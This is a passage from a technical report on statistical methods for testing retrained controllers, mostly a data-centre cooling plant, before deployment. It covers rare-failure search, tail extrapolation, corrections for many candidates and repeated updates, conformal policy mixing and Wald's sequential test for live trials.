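To estimate the failure rate, the team drew starting conditions in proportion to their ordinary probability multiplied by the square root of the predicted risk, then reweighted the results. The square root is there for the same reason as in the ideal logging policy. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% probability, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the robot and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for search, because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure,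 while a search can stop at the first one.

The method suits a controller that the operator retrains, because earlier versions leave a record of their failures. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The guided estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen. But the predictor helps only if the new version fails in ways similar to the old ones. Replaying the conditions of past failures is weaker still, since a controller may have learned to handle those cases. On one of the five humanoid controllers, replay found no failures, although the controller could still fall.

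Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied failure search to a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulations, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. More than 2,000 ordinary simulations produced no collision. One search method trained an adversary to choose the errors, rewarding it for likely errors and penalizing it for episodes without a collision. This method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method repeatedly kept the 30% of error patterns that brought the vehicles closest and trained a generative model to produce more like them. It caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs.

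Both methods chose errors in order to cause collisions, so neither percentage is a failure rate. By the rule of three, the 2,000 ordinary runs give a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate under the assumed errors, and the searches show only that the rate isn't zero. The adversary tended to find the same pattern of errors repeatedly. The generative model found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and involved more likely errors.

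A gate shouldn't block a candidate just because a search finds a failure. Every controller will fail under some disturbance, such as the loss of every chiller at once. Warner and colleagues examined nine collisions from the generative method and classed four as unavoidable because no braking could have prevented them. The other five were failures of the truck's planner. A similar check for a cooling plant is to run the old controller under each disturbance that defeats the candidate. The operator should also search for failures of the old controller, because disturbances chosen to defeat the candidate bias the comparison against it.

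### Tail-Influence Sampling

Rare-event sampling and splitting spend more of a simulation budget near failures. Tail-Influence Sampling, which Bourigault and colleagues developed, instead divides it by each step's effect on the CVaR estimate. Let $\sigma_g$ be the influence of a state-action pair $g$, meaning how much the CVaR estimate typically varies with one sampled outcome of that pair. With $n_g$ samples of each pair, the variance of the estimate is approximately

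$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g} ,$$

and the best allocation gives each pair a share of the samples proportional to $\sigma_g$. Suppose there are two pairs with influences of 9 and 1, and 100 samples to divide. An equal split gives a variance of 81/50 + 1/50 = 1.64, while a 90–10 split gives 81/90 + 1/10 = 1.

The method estimates each pair's influence from a pilot that samples every pair equally often. It then allocates most of the remaining samples according to these estimates and spreads the rest evenly in case the pilot underestimated some pairs. It calculates CVaR only from the samples taken after the pilot.

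The cliff-walking test had 149 state-action pairs, and each move went in the intended direction only a third of the time. The method estimated the average return over the worst tenth of runs. With a budget of 59,600 simulated steps, including the pilot, its mean squared error was 41% lower than when steps were allocated according to how often the policy visits each pair, and less than a hundredth of the error when they were split equally.

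In another test, each pair had a 1% chance of the bad outcome, which a pilot of 40 samples per pair misses 67% of the time. All the pairs mattered equally, so an equal split was the best allocation, and the method's squared error was 5.4 times that of the equal split. The safer version, which averages the influence-based and visit-based allocations, reduced this to 2.0 times. It works because even when the pilot misses a pair's rare bad outcome, it can still show that the policy visits that pair often. On multiple-choice questions that language models answered and then reviewed, the original method did worse than an equal split for two of six models, while the safer version had less than a tenth of the equal split's error for all six.

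An operator would have to divide temperatures, loads and equipment conditions into a manageable number of states before using this method. If a chiller trips on 0.2% of visits to a state, a pilot of 100 samples from that state has an 82% chance of missing the fault. Including known faults as separate states would be better, because the pilot would then sample them however rare they are. When failures are rarer than the tail fraction, a simpler allocation based on the mean may work just as well, because CVaR can then reduce to the mean.

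### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates the frequency of failures from days that came close. The analyst chooses a high threshold and looks only at the amounts by which days exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, as the threshold rises, the excess $X$ comes to follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

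Here σ is a scale, in degrees for a temperature, and ξ is a shape parameter that sets how quickly large excesses become rare. As ξ approaches zero, the formula approaches $e^{-x/\sigma}$, so exceeding the threshold by another σ is about 2.7 times rarer. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and the earlier Pareto loss with an index of 3 has ξ = 1/3. If ξ is negative, the excess can't be larger than $\sigma/|\xi|$.

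Suppose a candidate has run for 1,000 days. Its daily peak passed 24 °C on 50 of them and never passed 25 °C, and the fitted scale is 0.25 °C. With ξ = 0, the chance that a day passes 25 °C is 5% × $e^{-4}$ = 0.092%. Other shapes give very different answers:

| Shape ξ | Days above 25 °C | Average time between them | 0.1% CVaR of peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.0016% | 171 years | 24.8 °C |
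| 0 | 0.092% | 3 years | 25.2 °C |
| 0.2 | 0.26% | 1 year | 26.2 °C |

With 50 exceedances, the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish these rows clearly. If the best fit is ξ = 0, an approximate 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.35% of days. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.3% from the same 1,000 days without any assumption about the tail. The extrapolation therefore gives a more informative best estimate than zero, but it doesn't help the candidate pass a gate that uses upper bounds. If the operator has a physical reason to fix the shape at zero, the bound falls to about 0.24%.

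Lancelin and colleagues also fitted generalised Pareto tails to sets of 400 simulated summers. The correct answers lay within the resulting range, but for events near the once-in-10,000-years level, that range was up to four times as wide as the one from splitting. The fits depended heavily on which summers were in the set.

Cantelli's inequality bounds the violation rate without fitting a tail. In the simulated navigation task of *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, the limit was typically five standard deviations above the mean cost, which gives a bound of 1/(1 + 25) = 3.8%. That is about four times the actual rate of about 1%, but an estimate from a normal distribution would be off by a much larger factor.

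### Training controllers with these methods

Some researchers apply the same ideas during training, so that the candidate has a safer or more predictable tail before the deployment decision. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 2% by Cantelli's inequality, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the cost limit. The Cantelli training method pushes the controller towards that margin. In the navigation task, the margin was typically only five standard deviations, but the violation rate still stayed within 2% in 87% of training runs. The constraint reduced the reward to 4.0, compared with 69.0 for a controller trained without any limit, which exceeded the cost limit in half its episodes. A method that constrained CVaR met the 2% limit equally often and earned 6.4.

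Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a generalised Pareto tail during training to episodes whose cost is above average. They then require the average cost plus a high quantile of the fitted excess to stay within the limit. In simulated driving and robot tasks, the average cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. But an average below a limit is weak evidence about single episodes.

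Two features of the method would worry an operator who wanted to use the fitted tail as evidence when deciding whether to deploy. First, it uses the average cost as its threshold, which is a low threshold, while the theory applies to high ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ little from normal ones. Second, it multiplies each cost from earlier policies by its importance weight, a correction that suits an average better than a tail. For example, a cost of 10 with a weight of 3 enters the fit as a cost of 30.

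*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) trains a system so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate. The forecasting method, from Jones and colleagues (2025), scores each test case by how close the system came to failure. It then takes the highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of cases that exceed it. A straight line through these points, extended to rarer cases, predicts the worst score among many future cases. Using a straight line amounts to assuming that ξ = 0.

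The forecast fails when the test set lacks a rare kind of case that appears in deployment. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. They also built a simulated grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of layouts had many traps, so a test set of 96 layouts usually had none of these, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three.

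During training, the new method repeatedly split a large set of layouts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then adjusted the agent to reduce the forecast's error. On new layouts, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, and the worst result also improved. Ordinary further training for higher reward reduced the error by about as much, a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a correction fitted to the training layouts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

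A system could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model had to protect a password, training without a safeguard made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the parts of an update that would raise a risk score. The method also needs training sets large enough to contain the rare cases. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on the kinds of cases it had trained on. To include every rare kind of failure in training, an operator would first have to find them all, which is much of the testing problem.

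### Simulator errors, new mechanisms and costly failures

Critics object that simulators are least accurate in extreme conditions, where engineers have the least data to check them. Lancelin and colleagues' experiment supports this. They trained an AI weather model on 100 simulated years, and when they sampled heat waves directly from it, the estimated frequencies were wrong even for events that occur about once a decade. The model was still good enough to guide the splitting, because the physical climate model calculated what happened in each run. An inaccurate model can therefore help choose conditions as long as a better model, or real equipment, determines the outcome. When a better model determines the outcome, the estimated frequencies still depend on that model's accuracy. Lancelin and colleagues note that they did not examine how well their climate model's extremes match the real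 world.

Simulator errors matter less for failure search, because the operator can check each failure individually. If the simulator predicts that the candidate will respond too slowly when a pump stops at high load, staff can reproduce a mild version of that event on the plant and compare the response with the prediction. A confirmed failure is strong evidence against the candidate, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence for it, since the simulator may not include the fault that would make the candidate fail.

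Extrapolation has a different weakness. It can miss a new failure mechanism, which needn't follow the tail of normal operation. Suppose the candidate's daily peaks follow the ξ = 0 row of the table, but on 0.1% of days a temperature sensor sticks and the hall reaches 35 °C. A log of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of containing no such day. In that case, the fitted tail would put the chance of passing 30 °C at about one in 500 billion per day, when the true chance is one in a thousand. No choice of threshold or shape would fix this, because the near misses come from hot afternoons and contain no information about sensors. A record of warm days would likewise not have predicted the outage near Chicago, which followed a mistake in draining cooling towers.

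The best reply is to use extrapolation only for gradual overheating and to simulate known faults separately. The violation rate from these causes is then at most the sum of their individual rates. The sum includes stuck sensors, failed pumps and frozen towers if someone thought to list them, and staff can add each new incident. It omits causes nobody has thought of, so it estimates the violation rate from known causes and is not an upper bound on the total rate.

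Some failures are also too damaging to cause on real equipment. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to rare-event sampling partly because causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. An operator can reduce the risk by testing against a stricter limit, as Zhan and colleagues did when they lowered the limit on their small testbed to 22 °C. In the example above, the hall exceeded 24 °C on 5% of days under the candidate without any harm, so a short trial could measure that rate well. The trial would show whether an update makes near misses more common than under the old controller. To estimate the rate of real violations from that, the operator would still need a fitted tail or a physical model of how the hall gets from 24 °C to 25 °C.

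## What changes when many candidates are tested and updates are repeated

Retraining seldom produces just one candidate. Engineers vary the reward weights, the training period and the random seed, then pick from the results, as Zhan and colleagues did before their deployment. A gate that is sound for one candidate can fail badly for many. Suppose 20 candidates each overheat the hall on 1% of days, and each gets its own 299-day test. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of finishing without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is

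$$1-\left(1-0.99^{299}\right)^{20} \approx 64\% .$$

The operator can restore the 5% by dividing it among the candidates, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. With 20 candidates, each test has an error probability of 0.25% and needs 597 days without a violation. The requirement grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 826 days each for 200. Longer tests also block more good controllers. A controller that overheats the hall on 0.2% of days passes the 597-day test 30% of the time, compared with 55% before the correction.

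An operator can reduce testing by using logs or simulation to pick one candidate and running only that one for 299 days. The reduction disappears if the operator tries the runner-up whenever the first choice fails, because each attempt is another test.

Many of the promoted controllers can be unsafe even when every test has the right error probability. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates have a violation rate just over the 1% limit and the other ten have a rate of 0.2%. About 4.5 of the 90 and 5.5 of the ten would pass a 299-day test, so 45% of the promoted controllers would be over the limit. The test's 5% error probability is the share of unsafe candidates that pass, so many unsafe controllers can be promoted if retraining produces mostly unsafe candidates.

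### Choosing and testing on the same log

The same problem arises when an operator picks the candidate with the lowest estimated violation rate and then uses that estimate as evidence of safety. If 20 candidates each have a true violation rate of 1% and run for 400 days, the lowest observed rate averages about 0.2%. *Conformal Policy Control* connects this selection effect to the "optimizer's curse" from decision analysis.

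The Seldonian test avoids the bias by splitting the log, and the Bonferroni correction avoids it by allowing for every candidate. Both waste data when there are many candidates and the differences between them are small. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, propose a way to choose and test on the whole log:

1. For each candidate, calculate a lower confidence bound on how well it meets the requirements, and add random noise.
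2. Shortlist the candidates whose noisy bound exceeds a noisy threshold, up to a maximum number.
3. Recalculate the bounds for the shortlist alone, using all the data and a slightly stricter error probability.
4. Return the shortlisted candidate with the best estimated performance among those that pass. If none passes, keep the existing policy.

The noise keeps the shortlist from depending much on any one record. If replacing a record can change the probability of any shortlist by at most a factor of $e^{\gamma/\sqrt n}$, where $n$ is the number of records, then an overall error probability of δ requires testing the shortlist at

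$$(\delta-s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}-\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/s)}{2}}\right),$$

where $s$ is any number between 0 and δ. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 10%, the best choice of $s$ gives 8.1%. The test therefore becomes only a little stricter, and the correction for multiple candidates covers the shortlist instead of the full set.

Cho and colleagues tried this method on a technology company's text-message data. They had 2,949 candidate rules for deciding which users to message, and about 13,000 records for choosing and testing them. A new rule had to improve user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. The method found an acceptable rule up to four times as often as splitting and Bonferroni did, and it never returned an unacceptable one.

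However, by the paper's formulas, the noise at 13,000 records has a scale of at least 28, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the shortlist of ten would be close to a random draw. Most of the gain over Bonferroni probably comes from testing ten rules instead of 2,949. A near-random shortlist works if many candidates are good, but an operator with only a few good candidates would do better to draw up a shortlist from engineering knowledge before looking at the test data. The method also requires every action to have at least a known minimum probability in the log, which rules out logs from a fixed rule.

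### When promoted controllers produce the next log

The chance of an error also grows with repeated updates. If an operator tests one unsafe candidate a year at a 5% error probability, the chance of promoting at least one of them within ten years is 40%. To keep the total chance below 5% for the life of the plant, the operator can give the $k$th test an error probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, because these probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. The first test then needs 368 days without a violation, and the tenth needs 766.

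Each promotion also determines which data are collected next. Suppose two candidates both overheat the hall on 1% of days. Each runs for 100 days, and the operator keeps the one with fewer violations. On average, the winner's observed rate is 0.48% and the loser's is 1.52%. The winner's record will gradually become more accurate as it keeps running, but nobody runs the loser again, so its record is never corrected. The next controller may then learn from the log to avoid the loser's actions, even though the loser was no more likely to overheat the hall. An analyst who treats all the days as independent will also understate the winner's risk, because the operator kept it for its lucky start.

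Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor also lets small increases in violations accumulate. If each update may have a violation rate 10% higher than the last one's, the rate can rise 2.6-fold in ten updates. A fixed limit on the violation rate prevents this.

### Moving a candidate towards a safe policy

The method in *Conformal Policy Control* starts from a policy known to be safe and works out how far the plant can move towards the candidate. It limits how much likelier any action may become. For a limit β, the mixed policy chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

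$$\min\{\pi_{\text{candidate}}(a),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)\} .$$

In the fan example, the safe policy uses economy on 20% of days and the candidate uses it on 60%. With β = 0.5, the terms are 0.1 for economy and 0.4 for normal. These have the same 1:4 ratio as in the safe policy, so the mixed policy matches the safe policy. The mixed policy uses economy on 33% of days with β = 1 and on 50% with β = 2. With β = 3, it matches the candidate.

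The method tries values of β from the smallest upwards. For each, it reweights the logged losses, adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, and checks whether the weighted average is within the limit. It stops at the first value that fails and uses the one before. Suppose the log covers 1,000 days, 200 of them economy days, and the hall overheated on two of those 200. The limit is 0.4% of days. For the full candidate, the two logged violations and the imaginary one each have a weight of 3, so the estimate is (3 × 3) / 1,003 = 0.9%, which is too high. At β = 0.73, the plant would use economy on about 27% of days, each with a weight of 1.33, and the estimate is 0.4%, which meets the limit. The plant keeps about a sixth of the candidate's saving, whereas an ordinary gate would have rejected the candidate.

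For losses of 0 or 1 and a limit $p_{\max}$ below one half, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le p_{\max} + (1-p_{\max})\,\varepsilon ,$$

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record is swapped for another. For rare violations this extra term can matter more than the limit. With a limit of 1% and ε = 2%, the bound is about 3%. The proof also assumes exact weights, which take too long to calculate, so the experiments approximate all past policies by a single mixture.

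One experiment involved choosing which records to collect for three prediction tasks, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, with at most 20% of choices allowed to break a constraint. The method met that target while the predictions improved. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because fewer trials were wasted. The third used an artificial optimisation problem with a 40% limit. The search algorithm stayed within the limit at all three settings with the method, but not without it. None of these experiments involved an industrial plant, and limits of 20% to 60% are much looser than the 1% in the cooling example.

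If the safe policy is a fixed rule, the mixture can never include any other action.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

The guarantee above holds on average over the logs that operators might have collected. Suppose 100 operators use such a method with a 1% limit. Their controllers' violation rates average at most 1%, but 90 operators may have a rate of zero and the other ten a rate of 10%. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 5% would mean that about 95 of the operators have a rate of at most 1%. It would not limit the rate for the other five, whose halls might overheat every day, so neither guarantee implies the other.

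An average guarantee needs less data than a high-probability one. With no violations in the log and equal weights, the imaginary record gives an estimate of $1/(n+1)$, which reaches 1% after 99 days instead of 299. However, a controller with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing those 99 days without a violation. That may be acceptable to a company with hundreds of halls, because its total losses depend on the average. An operator with one hall has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

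Guo and colleagues aim for that version when one log serves to compare a whole set of candidates. Their method bounds the largest amount by which it has underestimated any candidate's risk:

$$T = \max_{\text{candidates}} \big(\text{true risk} - \text{estimated risk}\big) .$$

If the operator adds to every estimate a number that $T$ exceeds only with probability δ, all the resulting bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. The operator can then choose any candidate whose bound is within the limit, or use the safe fallback if there is none.

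To approximate that number, the method multiplies each record's contribution to the estimation error by a random draw from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate and takes the largest sum. It repeats this many times and takes a high percentile of the largest sums. All candidates share the same random draws, so similar candidates have similar sums. With δ = 5%, the margin is about 1.64 standard errors for 20 near-identical candidates and 2.80 for 20 unrelated ones, which is almost the same as with Bonferroni. Since updates of one controller usually resemble each other, their margin could be considerably smaller than Bonferroni's.

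The records need weights that reflect the whole history of promotions. The ideal weight for a record is the probability that it would have come last, considering every order in which the sequence of policies could have produced the log. Twenty records have more than $10^{18}$ orders, too many to go through, so Guo and colleagues approximate the weights. They tabulate the probability that each policy gives each logged action, then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. The last row contains the weights. In a test with 70 records, this approximation gave an estimated risk of 2.63%, compared with 2.44% from a much slower calculation.

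The guarantee holds only in the limit of large logs, and Guo and colleagues warn against reading it as an unconditional safety guarantee for a finite log. Like the previous method, this one adds an imaginary worst-case record, so its bound stays above zero even when the log contains no violations, unlike the resampling bound for CVaR. In that case, with a single candidate and equal weights, the bound is about $2.64/(n+1)$, which falls to 1% after 264 days. A candidate with a true violation rate of 1% then has a 7% chance of passing, rather than the nominal 5%. The proof also assumes that the policies settle down over time and that operating conditions are independent draws from one distribution, which isn't true of seasonal weather.

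The experiments covered four tasks:

| Task | Limit on risk | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 4% of cancers missed | 10% |
| Choosing one of six investments | 10% chance of the worst one | 10% |
| Answering safety questions, or declining to | 10% of answers wrong | 20% |
| Filtering claims in medical answers | Several, up to 10% false | 20% |

The method met its targets at the required frequency in all four, with 500 repetitions for each of the first two, 200 for the third and 1,000 for the fourth. On the first three, it also had the lowest risk of the methods compared. It was somewhat less accurate in diagnosis and answered fewer safety questions correctly, while investment returns stayed similar. These are not industrial plants either, and their limits allow far more failures than a cooling plant could tolerate.

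On the safety questions, Guo and colleagues also compared their method with Learn-then-Test, which tests candidates separately and assumes that all records come from the same distribution. With 512 or 1,024 initial records from the first policy, Learn-then-Test stayed within the limit. With 4,096, it exceeded the limit in later rounds because the old records outweighed those from recent policies. A cooling operator with ten years of logs could have the same problem if old records outweigh recent ones.

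The guarantee also applies to each round separately. With δ = 10%, an operator who runs 20 rounds could deploy an unsafe policy in two of them on average.

### The tail risk of the retraining procedure

If every promoted controller has a violation rate of at most 1%, the plant's rate over all of them is also at most 1%. The same is true of mean loss, but not of CVaR. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) gives a small example. One action always has a loss of 1, and another has a loss of 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. The average over the worst half of outcomes is 1 for both. A learning procedure chooses between them according to its first training record, and picks the fixed loss a quarter of the time. Its losses are then 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 9/16, 4/16 and 3/16, and the worst half of those averages 1.25.

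The difference arises because some policies can account for more of the whole procedure's worst outcomes than others. Suppose half of a plant's controller versions cost 172 every day, and the other half behave like controller B, which costs 90 on 99% of days and 500 on the rest. Every version has a 5% CVaR of 172, so a gate with a limit of 180 would pass them all. Over many updates, 0.5% of days cost 500 and half of all days cost 172, so the worst 5% of days average about 205, which is above the limit.

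Besbes and Rieger compare a learning procedure's CVaR with the best CVaR achievable by someone who knows the true distribution. In their numerical examples, which include deciding how much stock to order, this effect accounted for about 74% to 97% of the gap. Those examples don't involve controllers, so the share at a cooling plant could be quite different. An operator who sets a CVaR limit should still calculate CVaR over the pooled days of all recent versions as well as for each candidate.

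### Stages of a live trial

Logs and simulators can rule out some candidates, but the gate has to end with a trial on the plant. The trial can start with shadow running, in which the candidate receives live sensor readings and proposes actions while the running policy stays in control. A month of shadow running produces 8,640 proposals, which can reveal software faults, impossible setpoints and a candidate that the safety filter would keep overriding. It can't show what the candidate's actions would do, because the plant never carries them out.

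The next stage gives the candidate limited authority. It might control one cooling unit, or choose setpoints within 0.5 °C of the running policy's choice. Zhan and colleagues widened control in similar steps. The other units may compensate for the candidate's mistakes at this stage, so the operator should start a new count of violations when the candidate gets full authority.

Throughout the trial, a fallback controller should take over automatically when a reading approaches a limit. Staff will look at the results every day, so the operator also needs a rule for ending the trial that stays valid under daily checks. The fixed tests described earlier don't stay valid. If staff respond to each failed test by moving to the next one, from the 299-day test up to the one that allows four violations, the chance of passing a candidate with a 1% violation rate rises from 5% to 12%.

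### A sequential test for a doubled violation rate

Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows daily checking. Suppose the running policy overheats the hall on 1% of days, and the operator wants to know whether the candidate has doubled that to 2%. The test keeps a running number $M$, which starts at 1 and shows how much better a 2% rate explains the record than a 1% rate:

- After a day with a violation, multiply $M$ by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.
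- After a day without one, multiply $M$ by 0.98 / 0.99 = 0.9899.
- If $M$ reaches 20, withdraw the candidate.
- If $M$ falls to 1/20, promote it.

If the candidate's rate is 1%, the average daily multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899 = 1, so $M$ stays at 1 on average however long the trial lasts. Because $M$ is also never negative, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. By the same argument applied to $1/M$, a candidate with a 2% rate has at most a 5% chance of promotion. Both limits hold no matter when staff look at the results.

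A candidate with no violations passes after 296 days, and each violation adds about 69 days. The test withdraws a candidate only after at least five violations. That is too many if one of them is severe, so the operator can add a rule that a single severe event ends the trial. This rule cannot make promotion more likely.

The average length of the trial depends mainly on the old violation rate:

| Old rate | If the rate has doubled | If it is unchanged |
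|---|---|---|
| 5% of days | 140 days | 165 days |
| 1% of days | 750 days | 890 days |
| 0.1% of days | 21 years | 25 years |

A fixed-length test with the same two error probabilities would take about 1,570 days at an old rate of 1%, so checking as the data arrive roughly halves the trial, though it still takes more than two years. Candidates between the two rates take longest, nearly 1,400 days on average at a rate of 1.4%. The operator can set a maximum length and keep the old controller if the trial reaches it without a verdict. This doesn't raise the chance of promoting a bad candidate.

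Testing several candidates requires a stricter promotion boundary. For 20 candidates, the boundary moves from 1/20 to 1/400, and a candidate needs 591 days without a violation to reach it. A candidate whose trial began in September could still be promoted with a clean record the following June, before the hottest weeks, so the operator should also require a full summer under the candidate's control.

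The 5% row applies to the earlier near-miss example, in which the hall passed 24 °C on 5% of days. A trial of about five months could usually show whether an update had doubled that share.
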